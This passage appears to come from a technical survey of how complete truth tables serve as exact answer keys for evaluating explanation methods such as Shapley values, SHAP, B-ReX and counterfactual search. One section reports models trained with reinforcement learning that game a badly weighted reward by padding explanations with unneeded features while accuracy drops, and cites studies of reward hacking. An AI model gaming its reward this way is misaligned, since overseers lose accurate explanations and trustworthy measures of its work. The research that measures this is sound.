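| Trained on 148 algorithm records | 69% | 100% | +0.88 | 0 | 10.2 |
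| Trained on 2,000 algorithm records | 92% | 98% | +0.38 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 91% | +0.25 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Deletion algorithm | 100% | 100% | +0.27 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Single-flip | 52% | 52% | −1.08 | 28.0 | 0 |

The model trained on 2,000 algorithm records got seven more of the 64 requests right than Haiku, which is too small a difference to establish that it was better. The algorithm's advantage over Opus and Sonnet as a teacher is clearer. The researchers repeated the training with 148 records three times for each teacher. The models that learned from the algorithm scored 69%, 88% and 97%, and those that learned from Opus and Sonnet scored 53%, 41% and 36%.

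The benefit of having more records is less certain. The researchers attribute a gain of 23 percentage points to the increase from 148 to 2,000 records, but they compared only one run of each. The 148-record run they used was the worst of three, and the best of those three scored higher than the 2,000-record run.

### What happened on unfamiliar policies

The researchers then tested the trained models on three public policies with three, seven and ten features. The model trained on 2,000 algorithm records still gave sufficient answers 94% of the time, but its share of exact answers fell from 92% to 48%. Nearly half of its answers listed features that guaranteed the decision but included unnecessary ones. Haiku, given the same instruction, was exact on all 47 public-policy requests that both it and the trained models received.

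The number of tests suggests that the models that had learned from the deletion algorithm went wrong because they had learned a routine that fitted one policy, and only part of it worked elsewhere. The algorithm needs only three tests on the three-feature policy, but the models made ten, as they had on the original policy. On the two larger policies, where the algorithm needs seven and ten tests, they made about fourteen.

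The original policy might have been unusually hard to generalize from, so the researchers also trained a model on 80 algorithm records from five public policies and tested it on the original. It found the exact reason for 92% of requests from the five public policies but only 28% of requests from the original, well below single-flip.

A test of sufficiency alone would not have revealed this, because sufficiency fell only from 98% to 94%, which would have suggested that the skill had transferred. The exact score can also mislead on easy policies. The models trained on Opus and Sonnet records scored 50% to 58% exact across the three public policies. This looked like good transfer, but the models tended to cite few features, which helps when the correct reasons are short, and they were never exact on the public policy with ten features.

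### Using the exact score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded highly. A flawed grader can reward bad answers, and models learn to exploit this. With a complete table, the researchers could compute the correct reward for every reason. They started from the model trained on Opus and Sonnet records, because the one trained on 2,000 algorithm records received the same reward for all its attempts at a request, which left the method nothing to learn from.

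Training with the first reward still made the explanations worse. The reward gave 0.25 for sufficiency, up to 0.25 for covering a reason and only 0.20 for an exact answer, with smaller amounts for precision and for answering at all. If a request has one minimal reason with three features, the exact answer earns 1.00, the same answer with an irrelevant feature added earns 0.76, and an answer missing one of the three earns 0.47. Citing all ten features earns 0.70. A model that is unsure about a feature therefore does better by including it. After 25 training steps, the average reward had risen slightly, but the exact score had fallen from 58% to 33% and the surplus had grown from 0.5 to 2.0 features.

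It is usually hard to tell whether a failure like this comes from the grader or from the reward's design. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of criteria, and they compared its grades with those of three stronger models. By the end of training with a weak grader, the stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the medical criteria that the grader had newly credited. A better grader made far fewer errors, but judges who did not use the list still preferred the answers from before training. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their three judges are not ground truth. For the access policy, the grader made no errors, so the padding must have come from how the reward weighted the scores.

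The researchers then gave 0.50 for an exact answer and deducted 0.05 for each surplus feature. Under this scheme, adding one irrelevant feature to the three-feature reason lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.41, and citing all ten features earns less than 0.05. The share of exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on the 24 requests used to monitor training, a gain of five requests. On the 64 separate test requests, it rose from 53% to 56%, which could easily be chance.

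After training, the model stopped querying altered requests and spent all 30 turns testing sets of features. A second run, from another copy of the starting model, also moved towards testing sets, but its exact score fell to 6%. Two short runs with such different results are little evidence of whether an exact reward can improve accuracy in general.

Longer training runs on a related task did improve performance. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) created a family of policies over the same 124,416 requests and trained a four-billion-parameter model to write a short explanation of a decision. The reward combined precision with coverage of a minimal reason. After 150 steps, the model's average score on policies left out of training rose from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

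They also trained the model with deliberately flawed rewards and used the table to track the true score at every step. When the reward measured only sufficiency, it reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. By the end, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough. In ten repeats with other software and models, the sufficiency reward always led to a lower true score than the exact reward, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.2.

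Some imperfect rewards did not cause this harm. When a language model identified the cited features for the reward, the trained model ended at 0.865, level with the exact reward. A reward computed from an outdated policy with one rule missing gave 0.875 and 0.840. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that training depends mostly on which explanations the reward ranks higher, and these two rewards still ranked most pairs correctly.

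An exact answer key can also give a misleading result if the evaluator combines coverage and precision into one score. On real public policies outside the training set, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest combined score of any version, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, so its coverage of a minimal reason averaged 0.965, which outweighed its precision of only 0.702.

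## Do feature-attribution methods give the right answer on complete truth tables?

Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same decision. Some of those scores may be wrong, or the methods may be measuring different things. With a complete table, an evaluator can distinguish these two possibilities by calculating each feature's correct score under a stated definition and comparing every method's scores with it.

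### Twelve features and 4,096 rows

Tritscher, Ring and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* (2020). They worked on fraud detection in business records, whereas most attribution methods had been developed and tested on images.

The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* describes data sets that each have 12 true-or-false features and contain all 4,096 combinations exactly once. The label depends on only some of the features. In the XOR ("exclusive or") data set, the label is true if exactly one of the first two features is true, and the other ten have no effect. An extra column lists the relevant features for every row.

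The researchers trained a neural network on each function until it got every row right. Each function's truth table was then also a complete table of the network's decisions, so nobody could blame a wrong explanation on poor training.

Their definition of relevance came from the mathematics of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are either true or false. As Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues describe it, a feature is relevant if it is decisive for the part of the formula that contains it. In "true and false", only the false input is relevant, because changing it would make the formula true. An explanation passed only if its top-scoring features were exactly the relevant ones.

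The University of Würzburg's *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tested eight methods, and many of them failed even on XOR. Most did better on functions without XOR, but their performance fell quickly as those functions became more complex.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and added their own tool, B-ReX. The next table gives the percentage of rows on which each method's top features exactly matched the relevant ones. The last column is for a formula that joins two XORs with an AND.

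| Method | How it scores a feature | AND | OR | XOR | XOR and XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | estimates its degree of responsibility | 99 | 99 | 100 | 64 |
| DeepLIFT | traces the difference from a reference input back through the network | 96 | 81 | 83 | 73 |
| Shapley sampling | estimates its Shapley value from random orders of features | 88 | 88 | 69 | 54 |
| Saliency | measures how steeply the output changes with the feature | 84 | 74 | 68 | 77 |
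| Input × gradient | multiplies that slope by the feature's value | 14 | 64 | 20 | 31 |
| Kernel SHAP | estimates its Shapley value by fitting a weighted linear model | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Shapley sampling scored 88% on AND, while Kernel SHAP scored 7%. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so a gap that large must come from the estimation. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues ran the standard methods with the default settings of Captum, a software library, and Kernel SHAP might have done better with other settings.

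On XOR, Shapley sampling's failures also came from how the tool estimated or ranked the values, not from their definition. The output is true on half of all rows. Fixing one of the two features XOR uses leaves that share at one half, and fixing the other moves it to 1 or 0. The exact Shapley values are therefore 1/4 for both features if the output is true, −1/4 for both if it is false, and 0 for the ten unused features. Ranking features by the absolute size of these values would identify the right two on all 4,096 rows, whereas Shapley sampling did so on 69%.

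### Responsibility as the answer key

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues thought that the 2020 test's definition of relevance mishandled backups such as "true or true", and that a few hand-written formulas might give a biased picture. They therefore used the degree of responsibility as the answer key and generated formulas at random.

For each size from three to ten variables, the researchers generated ten formulas that used only AND and OR, and ten that could also contain NOT and XOR. Formulas with only AND and OR are always monotone, while the others usually are not. The networks again had 12 inputs, so every formula left some inputs unused. The researchers ran each method on every row.

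They also changed the scoring. An all-or-nothing match treats an explanation with one misplaced feature like one that is entirely wrong, so they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of shares are. Suppose *P* contains each feature's share of the total responsibility and *Q* its share of the total attribution. If *M* is the average of the two, the divergence is

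JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *Q*ᵢ log(*Q*ᵢ/*M*ᵢ),

where the sums run over the features. It is 0 if the shares are identical. If the two sets give weight to entirely different features, it reaches its maximum, which is 1 for logarithms to base 2 and about 0.69 for natural logarithms. The paper does not state which base it uses or how it turns negative attributions into shares.

A method that computed Shapley values perfectly would still lose marks under this key. For Ben, the successful loan applicant from the eight-row example, responsibilities of 1/2, 1 and 1/2 become shares of 25%, 50% and 25%, while exact Shapley values of 0, 3/8 and 1/8 become 0%, 75% and 25%. Both calculations are correct, but the divergence between the two sets of shares is 0.14 in base 2.

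Here are the average divergences, where lower is better. Integrated Gradients, which was not in the earlier table, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the actual input.

| Method | 3 variables, with NOT and XOR | 10 variables, with NOT and XOR | 10 variables, AND and OR only |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.021 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.075 |
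| DeepLIFT | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.072 |
| Saliency | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.146 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.139 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.206 |
| Input × gradient | 0.319 | 0.342 | 0.487 |

B-ReX came first in every column, but Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues built B-ReX and also chose the key. It was also the only tool in the comparison that tries to estimate responsibility. B-ReX divides the features into blocks and hides some blocks by setting their features to a third value, "unassigned". For each block, it looks for the smallest set of other blocks that makes this one decisive. If that set contains *k* blocks, every feature in the block gets a provisional score of 1/(*k* + 1). B-ReX then splits the block and repeats the process inside it.

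So the ranking mostly shows which tool comes closest to responsibility, and a tool designed for that purpose should do well. B-ReX's accurate approximation is still useful, because computing responsibility exactly for a general formula takes exponential time. But its lead shrinks as formulas grow. For formulas with NOT and XOR, its divergence was less than a third of Integrated Gradients' at three variables and more than two thirds at ten. In another test, on a fixed family of formulas that contain XOR, B-ReX found exactly the right features on 38% of rows with ten variables, compared with 24% for Saliency.

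The 0.269 for Shapley sampling is harder to interpret because it is the score of an estimate, not of exact Shapley values. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues blame the sampling. An input to an XOR can raise or lower the output depending on the other inputs, so the estimate depends heavily on which combinations the tool samples. Ben's case suggests that some of the divergence would remain even without sampling error. The researchers could have measured how much by calculating exact Shapley values from the same 4,096-row tables and scoring those.

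### How well SHAP estimates Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva had already compared estimated with exact values in 2023. They tested SHAP, the most popular software for estimating Shapley values, on six public data sets with six to ten binary features. For each data set, they trained a decision tree and converted it into a type of logical circuit for which exact Shapley values can be computed efficiently. They compared the two sets of values on every possible input, 3,200 in total. To match the assumptions of the exact calculation, they gave SHAP data drawn evenly from the whole input space.

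SHAP's numbers never matched the exact ones. The researchers therefore compared only the order of the features, reasoning that people mainly use attributions to see which features matter most. SHAP's order matched the exact one for 113 of the 3,200 inputs (3.53%), all from two of the six trees.

The test is demanding because a single pair of features in the wrong order counts as a failure, and ten features form 45 pairs. A random order would get about half the pairs wrong. On the two trees with ten features, SHAP got at most 12 of the 45 wrong for 96% of inputs, which is far better than chance. But for almost 30% of all 3,200 inputs, it put more than eight pairs in the wrong order, so a reader who relied on a feature's exact position would often be misled.

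These are errors in SHAP's estimates of the exact Shapley values. Anyone with a complete table can avoid them by calculating the values directly.

### Exact values that disagree with relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva also found a problem that exact calculation does not remove. They went through all 65,536 functions of four binary features, computed the exact Shapley values for each of the 16 inputs and compared them with relevance. They counted the functions that had at least one input with a given disagreement:

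| Disagreement | Functions with at least one case |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value and a relevant one has zero, for the same input | 3.96% |

The problem in the first row is less serious than it sounds. In "true and false", the false input guarantees the result and the true input is irrelevant. The exact Shapley values are −3/8 for the false input and +1/8 for the true one, so the irrelevant input gets some credit, but ranking the two by absolute value still puts the relevant input first.

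A wrong ranking is more serious. The 61.72% figure counts every function with a wrong ranking for at least one of its 16 inputs. About 10% of all inputs (105,184 of 1,048,576) have a wrong ranking. But most functions of four features are irregular and unlike anything a bank or hospital would use, so the six decision trees are a better guide to practice. For those trees, exact Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 995 of the 3,200 inputs, or 31%. The rate varied from 3% for one tree to 59% for another.

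In one of the four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature gets the Shapley value that is largest in magnitude. For the input 0001, the function returns 1. It returns 0 when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three differs from its value in 0001, and 1 otherwise. Changing any one of those three alone therefore reverses the decision, and keeping all three guarantees it whatever the first feature is. This makes the first feature irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −0.172, while the other three get 0.120 each.

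The first feature's Shapley value is negative because having a 0 there made the actual decision less likely on average. The function returns 1 whenever this feature is 1, but in only five of the eight rows where it is 0. A reader who ignores the minus sign and looks for the biggest number would wrongly conclude that the decision depended mainly on this feature.

### Does this refute Shapley values?

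Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining decisions and will "almost surely mislead" people in some uses. Their argument relies on earlier advocates' claim that a feature with no influence on a prediction would get a contribution of zero. In the lending example, Ana's guarantor is irrelevant but has a Shapley value of 1/8, which seems to contradict this claim.

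A feature with no influence is guaranteed a Shapley value of zero if "no influence" has its mathematical meaning, which is that fixing the feature never changes the average decision, whichever other features are already fixed. Ana's guarantor does not meet this condition, so its non-zero value is consistent with the guarantee.

Létoffé and colleagues later gave a stronger example in support of the critics. Their model has two binary features and returns a number. If the first feature is 1, the model returns 1. If the first feature is 0, it returns −1/2 when the second is 0 and 3/2 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the result of 1, so changing the second has no effect.

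The Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and 1/4 for the second. Fixing the first feature raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if nothing else is fixed, but lowers it from 5/4 to 1 if the second is already fixed, and the two changes cancel. The values correctly describe these averages, but as an answer to "Why did the model return 1?" they give all the credit to the wrong feature. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples for models with continuous inputs whose output changes continuously, so the disagreement does not depend on the table being small.

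The same group has since narrowed its criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the problem lies in the quantity that the method divides among the features, usually the average output, rather than in the use of Shapley values as such.

How much it counts even against that application depends on what people use the scores for. Létoffé and colleagues call scores misleading if they disagree with relevance, so the conclusion that SHAP misleads is partly a matter of definition. Neither they nor Huang and Marques-Silva tested whether people who read the scores draw false conclusions. But the complete tables prove that it is a mistake to take a score of zero to mean that a decision did not depend on a feature.

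Some researchers also defend SHAP by its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote 2025 work by He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge the criticism but point to SHAP's wide use and its part in discoveries in science, engineering and business. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour and that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions based on SHAP. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because Shapley values can answer some of the questions researchers used SHAP for, such as which factors raise a model's predictions on average.

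### The corrected scores

*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the group's own replacement, a version of the Shapley value based on whether a set of features is sufficient for the decision rather than on the classifier's average output. Its scores therefore agree with feature relevance.

In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that such a repair would be practical. Anyone who could compute the corrected scores could also tell which features are irrelevant, and for the kind of circuit they studied, that problem is NP-complete, meaning no efficient general method is known. The new software, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. With a complete table, the scores can be computed exactly and sufficiency can be checked on every input.

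The corrected scores lose some information. Fixing more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so no score can be negative. Ana's corrected scores rightly leave out her guarantor, but they do not show that having one generally helps an applicant, whereas the usual Shapley value does. Testing the corrected scores against relevance would not be informative, because the group chose the formula to agree with relevance.

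Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on 11 data sets, giving both tools the same sampled inputs. They scored the similarity of the two rankings from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average similarity was 0.00 for images of handwritten digits, about 0.5 and 0.7 for two data sets with six binary features, and 0.84 for the iris data set. The iris data have only four features, so two rankings have fewer ways to differ.

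These averages also combine two problems that complete tables can separate: the tools estimate different quantities, and both do so imperfectly. For the two data sets with six binary features, the researchers could have calculated both kinds of score exactly from 64 rows and seen how much of the difference was due to the definitions.

### When the key comes from the wiring

*Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (2024), a benchmark from Ben-Gurion University, uses the truth tables of four standard electronic circuits with 5 to 14 inputs. The largest table has 16,384 rows. The researchers reversed the output of one logic gate at a time and listed the rows on which the circuit's output changed. An explainer then had to identify the inputs responsible for each changed output.

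An algorithm produces the answer key by tracing the circuit backwards from its output. At the last gate, it finds the smallest set of incoming signals that would change the gate's result if reversed. It then repeats this for the gates that produced those signals until it reaches the circuit's inputs.

The benchmark gives credit for partial matches, unlike the all-or-nothing test of 2020. For example, if the key contains three inputs, one measure is the share of the explainer's top three inputs that are correct. On the smallest circuit, Kernel SHAP averaged 0.80 on this measure and another SHAP method averaged 0.79. LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on similar inputs, was significantly worse than both at ranking a correct input near the top. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several amounts of background data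 and reported the best result for each circuit.

Kernel SHAP did well here but scored 7% on the AND function. The two tests differ in their models, settings, keys and scoring, so neither percentage measures Kernel SHAP's general accuracy.

The backward trace can also produce a different key than the complete table does. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* prints one altered version of the smallest circuit, in which an output depends on the second to fifth inputs. This output is 0 only if the fifth input is 1, the second is 0, and the third and fourth are not both 1. When all four inputs are 0, the trace names the fifth input. This matches the table, in which that input's value alone guarantees an output of 1.

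When all four inputs are 1, the trace selects the third and fourth. Together they guarantee the output, but so does the second input alone, which the trace omits. An explainer that ranked the second input first would lose marks for a correct answer. The trace makes this mistake because it flips the signals entering a gate one at a time, although here two of those signals depend on the same earlier gate and cannot always change separately. Its answer key therefore depends partly on the circuit's wiring, and another circuit with the same truth table could have a different key.

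### When there is no obvious reference input

Many attribution methods explain an output by comparing the input with a reference input, or baseline, that is supposed to be neutral. The right scores then depend on the baseline, and for some functions nobody has a good reason to prefer one baseline over another.

For XOR, Shapley values depend on the baseline. Suppose both inputs are true, so the output is false. With a baseline of "false, false", the output is the same, and both features get zero. With a baseline of "false, true", only the first feature differs, so it gets all the credit. Averaging over all four rows as baselines gives each feature −1/4. Yet reversing either input would change the output, regardless of the baseline.

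*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark containing small neural networks built by hand to behave in known ways. It can turn any formula made from AND, OR and NOT into such a network, but it has answer keys only for plain AND and plain OR because the researchers found it too difficult to define a baseline for formulas in general. For other formulas, it uses infidelity, one of the indirect scores that a complete table was supposed to replace.

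For AND and OR, Lee and colleagues use the all-true or all-false input as the baseline, whichever has the opposite output to the input being explained. They divide the change in output equally among the features whose values differ from the baseline. If three of an AND's ten features are false, each of the three gets a third of the credit. The degree of responsibility also gives these three equal scores and the other seven zero, so both keys put the same features first for these two functions.

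General formulas are a problem only for answer keys that need a baseline. Relevance and responsibility do not need one, and an evaluator can compute both for any formula small enough to tabulate. Lee and colleagues could have used either, but their benchmark is for methods that produce numbers relative to a baseline, and it would have penalised those methods for computing what they were designed to compute.

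Their results for AND and OR also show that two networks with identical complete tables can get different scores from the same method. On the hand-built networks, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT matched the key exactly. On networks that learned the same two functions from data, both methods had mean squared errors of 0.03 to 0.05, even though the networks' outputs were almost perfect. Integrated Gradients depends on how a network responds to values between true and false, which never appear in a truth table. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own networks, which classified every row correctly but had to learn some slope between the rows.

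## What does a complete table leave undecided?

A complete table covers only the inputs on its list, and the list has to be short enough to query in full. The table records the classifier's decisions but not how the classifier reached them. Some of these limits have good remedies, and others restrict what anyone can conclude from a score.

### How fast the rows multiply

Twenty yes-or-no features have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and ten features with ten values each have 10^10, or ten billion. Whether that is too many depends on how long each query takes and how much it costs. A computer that evaluates a formula a million times a second would fill the first table in about a second and the second in under three hours. A language model that takes a second per answer would need 12 days for the first and 317 years for the second. Running many queries at once saves time but not money. At a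 tenth of a cent per query, the two tables would cost about $1,000 and $10 million. The access policy is a short program, so its table can have 124,416 rows, whereas each of the language models' tables has fewer than 2,000.

Researchers can sometimes get exact answers without listing the table's rows. Most of the reference explanations depend on whether some input keeps certain values but receives a different decision. A researcher who has the classifier's internal numbers can write the classifier as a set of constraints and use a solver, a program that either finds such an input or proves that none exists. The solver can rule out whole regions of the input space at once. The deletion algorithm then works as before, with a solver call replacing each search through the table.

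*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies this idea to image networks that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. An earlier solver-based method had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons. To handle larger ones, *VERIX* gives a weaker guarantee than a minimal sufficient reason does. Its explanation is a set of pixels that fixes the decision as long as every other pixel changes by no more than 5% for digits, or 0.5% for traffic signs. Even with this restriction, an explanation took almost three minutes on average for a digit and 14 minutes for a traffic sign.

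Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, kept the full guarantee and used smaller models. They explained 3,755 decisions on 21 data sets with 7 to 60 features. A complete table for 60 features would have more than 10^18 rows even if each feature had only two values. The models were tree ensembles, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and neural networks with 273 to 1,121 parameters. The solvers found an explanation for every decision, in about two seconds on average for the ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks.

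These explanations are a stronger form of counterfactual that also lists the features that must stay the same. Ana, the refused applicant from the eight-row example, could learn that a payslip would get her the loan as long as she kept her job, whether or not she had a guarantor. An ordinary counterfactual would cover only row 111, but this one also covers row 110. The wider coverage partly answers the complaint that a counterfactual describes only one other point. The extra coverage varied between models. On average, 58% of the features could take any value in explanations for the tree ensembles, but only 17% in explanations for the networks.

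Listing every closest counterfactual was much harder. Ignatiev and colleagues tried it on the tree ensembles, and 428 of the 3,755 searches hit a five-minute limit. The completed searches found a median of 19 equally close counterfactuals and a maximum of 17,697. An evaluator may not need the full list to test one proposed counterfactual, because she can use the solver to check whether any closer input changes the decision. For networks, the solver's result has a small tolerance, because Ignatiev and colleagues counted a change of class only if the new class led by at least 0.0001.

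Another way to avoid listing the inputs is to convert a network into a decision tree. Monke and colleagues do this for networks whose neurons output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. Once it is known which neurons output zero, such a network reduces to one linear formula. Their tree tests the neurons in turn and has the resulting formula at the end of each branch.

A network with *n* of these hidden neurons can have up to 2^*n* branches, so the program RENTT builds only the branches that a supplied data set reaches. An input with a new pattern of active neurons has no branch to follow. A tree with missing branches cannot prove that a set of values guarantees a decision, because a missing branch might contain an exception. Keeping every reachable branch would solve this but take more time and memory. Even the pruned tree would need an estimated 31 to 630 gigabytes for a network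 with 10,000 hidden neurons. The program currently handles only fully connected networks, and the tree matches the network exactly only if each neuron's response consists of straight-line pieces.

Huang and Marques-Silva used logical circuits with no missing branches, but they built them from decision trees, which are much easier to convert than most networks.

None of these methods comes close to handling a large language model. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 is about 24 million times as large as the largest network that Ignatiev and colleagues explained. The methods also need the model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their main models. For language models, a small table is still the practical way to get an exact answer key.

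### What happens between the rows

Suppose a model's decision about a particular house changes from "below" to "above" at 3,050 square feet, and the table lists sizes in steps of 500. The table then has "below" at 3,000 and "above" at 3,500. If the house has 2,500 square feet, its minimal counterfactual in the table is 3,500, an increase of 1,000, although 550 would be enough. The table overstates the smallest change by 450 square feet, which is less than one step.

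An explainer's answer of "3,100 square feet" would be correct and more precise than the answer key. But the table has no row for 3,100, and an evaluator who rounded it to the nearest listed size would look up 3,000 and mark the answer invalid. Mayne and colleagues prevented this by telling the models which values they could use.

The error stays within one step only if the decision changes at most once between neighbouring rows. An irregular model might output "above" only from 3,100 to 3,400 square feet. The rows for 3,000 and 3,500 would then both contain "below", so the table would show no boundary there, and the nearest counterfactual in the table could be much further away.

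A coarse table is better at disproving claims about the full range of values than at proving them. Its existing rows remain true when more are added between them. A listed input that changes the decision is still a valid counterfactual on any finer grid, and a set of features that fails to guarantee the decision on the coarse grid also fails on the finer one. But a set that guarantees the decision for every listed input might fail for an unlisted one, and the closest listed counterfactual might not be the closest overall.

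A complete table does not show how the model's decisions depend on features that the researcher left out. Every house in the table is in the United States in 2015, so the table cannot show whether the model would use the same threshold for another country or year. The template's wording is also fixed, although in the 50-paraphrase test, rewording it had little effect on one model's decisions about income.

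More queries can locate a boundary more precisely where that matters. If two neighbouring rows have different decisions, a researcher can query the midpoint, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat. Nine queries narrow a gap of 500 square feet to less than one square foot. This method finds one boundary but can't rule out others in the same gap.

For tree ensembles, a table can be exact even when the features are continuous. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so all values between two consecutive thresholds have the same effect. Ignatiev and colleagues use these intervals to list the closest counterfactuals. A table with one row for each combination of intervals would cover every possible input, but nine thresholds on each of ten features would require 10^10 rows. A neural network's inputs cannot be divided this way, because its decision boundaries generally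 depend on several features at once.

### Rows that describe nobody

The house table includes unrealistic homes, such as those with 500 square feet, five bedrooms and four bathrooms. Such rows can make a sufficient reason longer than it needs to be, as the two rows with a payslip but no job did for Ben. Wu and colleagues object to requiring explanations to hold for every possible input, which they consider neither necessary nor realistic.

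Dropping those rows also changes his Shapley values. If the remaining six rows count equally, his job's value falls from 0 to −1/36, his payslip's rises from 3/8 to 17/36, and his guarantor's falls from 1/8 to 1/18. His job now counts slightly against him, although the lender's rule hasn't changed.

Even when every row describes a possible applicant, Shapley values depend on how common each kind of applicant is. The next table shows Ana's values for three groups of applicants. In each group, half have a payslip and half have a guarantor, independently of each other and of whether they are employed.

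| Share of applicants who are employed | Job | Missing payslip | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | −0.450 | −0.275 | +0.225 |
| Half (equal weights) | −0.250 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Nine in ten | −0.050 | −0.475 | +0.025 |

If few applicants have jobs, Ana's job counts most against her. Otherwise, her missing payslip counts most. An explainer that named her job as the main factor would be right for one lender's applicants and wrong for another's, even if both lenders used the same rule. Her minimal sufficient reason and her minimal counterfactuals are the same in all three groups.

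The weight given to each row also affects an explainer's overall score. In the validity scores that Mayne and colleagues report for houses, a tiny house with five bedrooms counts as much as an ordinary one. Because the evaluator has already recorded every decision, she can correct this without new queries, either by reweighting the rows or by publishing one score for all rows and another for the plausible ones.

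Deciding which rows are plausible is harder. Ignatiev and colleagues cite several methods that exclude impossible combinations, including one that extracts the constraints from data. A constraint learned this way might exclude people who are rare but possible. For a security policy, excluding any strange request would be a mistake, because an attacker can choose to send it.

### When the same question gets different answers

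A language model that picks its words partly at random may give different decisions for the same input. Each row then has a probability instead of a decision. The natural choice is to record the more common answer, but the evaluator has to repeat the query to find it.

Suppose the more common answer appears with probability *p*. The number of repeats that gives a 95% chance of the majority coming out right is roughly

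*n* ≈ 2.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − ½)².

| Probability of the more common answer | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 70% | about 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 51% | about 6,800 |

When a row's probability is near 50%, halving its distance from 50% quadruples the number of repeats needed. At exactly 50%, the row has no majority. These figures are for a single row. To have a 95% chance of getting all 1,600 house rows right, an evaluator would need about six times as many repeats for each row at a given probability.

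If a model's answers are erratic only near its boundary, a few repeated queries per row are enough for most of the table, and the evaluator can use the remaining queries on rows with mixed answers. But those rows also determine which counterfactual is minimal. Suppose a model answers "below" 55% of the time for one house and "above" 55% of the time for its neighbour. By majority, the second house is a valid counterfactual for the first. An evaluator who queried each house once would get "below" for the first and "above" for the second only about 30% of the time.

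Some models report the probability of each possible answer, so one query gives the value for the row. This doesn't work as well for reasoning models, whose final answer depends on the reasoning they write, which can vary between runs. Turning off the randomness gives each row a single answer, but the table then describes the model under a setting that its users may not have.

The evaluator could also keep the probabilities and adapt the definitions to them. The definition of Shapley values needs no change, since it already uses averages. For a sufficient reason, she would have to choose a cut-off, such as requiring the classifier to give the same answer at least 95% of the time on every matching row.

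### Same table, different workings

The lending rule could run as either of two programs that produce the same eight decisions. One checks whether the applicant is employed, then checks for a payslip if she is or a guarantor if she isn't. The other checks for the payslip and guarantor first. It grants the loan if the applicant has both, refuses if she has neither, and checks whether she is employed only if she has exactly one.

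Both programs refuse an applicant with no job, no payslip and no guarantor, but the first doesn't check her payslip and the second doesn't check her job. Under the American rule, a creditor's reasons must describe the factors "actually considered", which, read literally, would require different notices for the two refusals. The table shows that having no job and no guarantor is enough for refusal, as is having no payslip and no guarantor, but it doesn't show which pair of facts the program used.

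Trained networks differ in this way too. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add whole numbers and start again from zero at 59, as a clock starts again at 12. A complete table of their answers has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries. Some networks place the numbers around a circle and add the two angles. Others find the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and work out which slice of the circle it falls in. Two networks that get every sum right have identical tables, whichever method they use.

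An evaluator could tell these two methods apart by recording the network's scores as well as its decisions. A network gives each possible answer a score and picks the answer with the highest one. Zhong and colleagues found that, in networks that use the midpoint, the score of the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between the two numbers. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet, and the score is low. Networks that add the angles do not show this pattern.

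Access to the network's internals helps even more. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trains transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks with only about 100 possible inputs. The smallest have about 12,000 parameters, so a researcher can record what every neuron does on every input. The researcher can then test a claim about the network's workings on all possible inputs rather than a sample.

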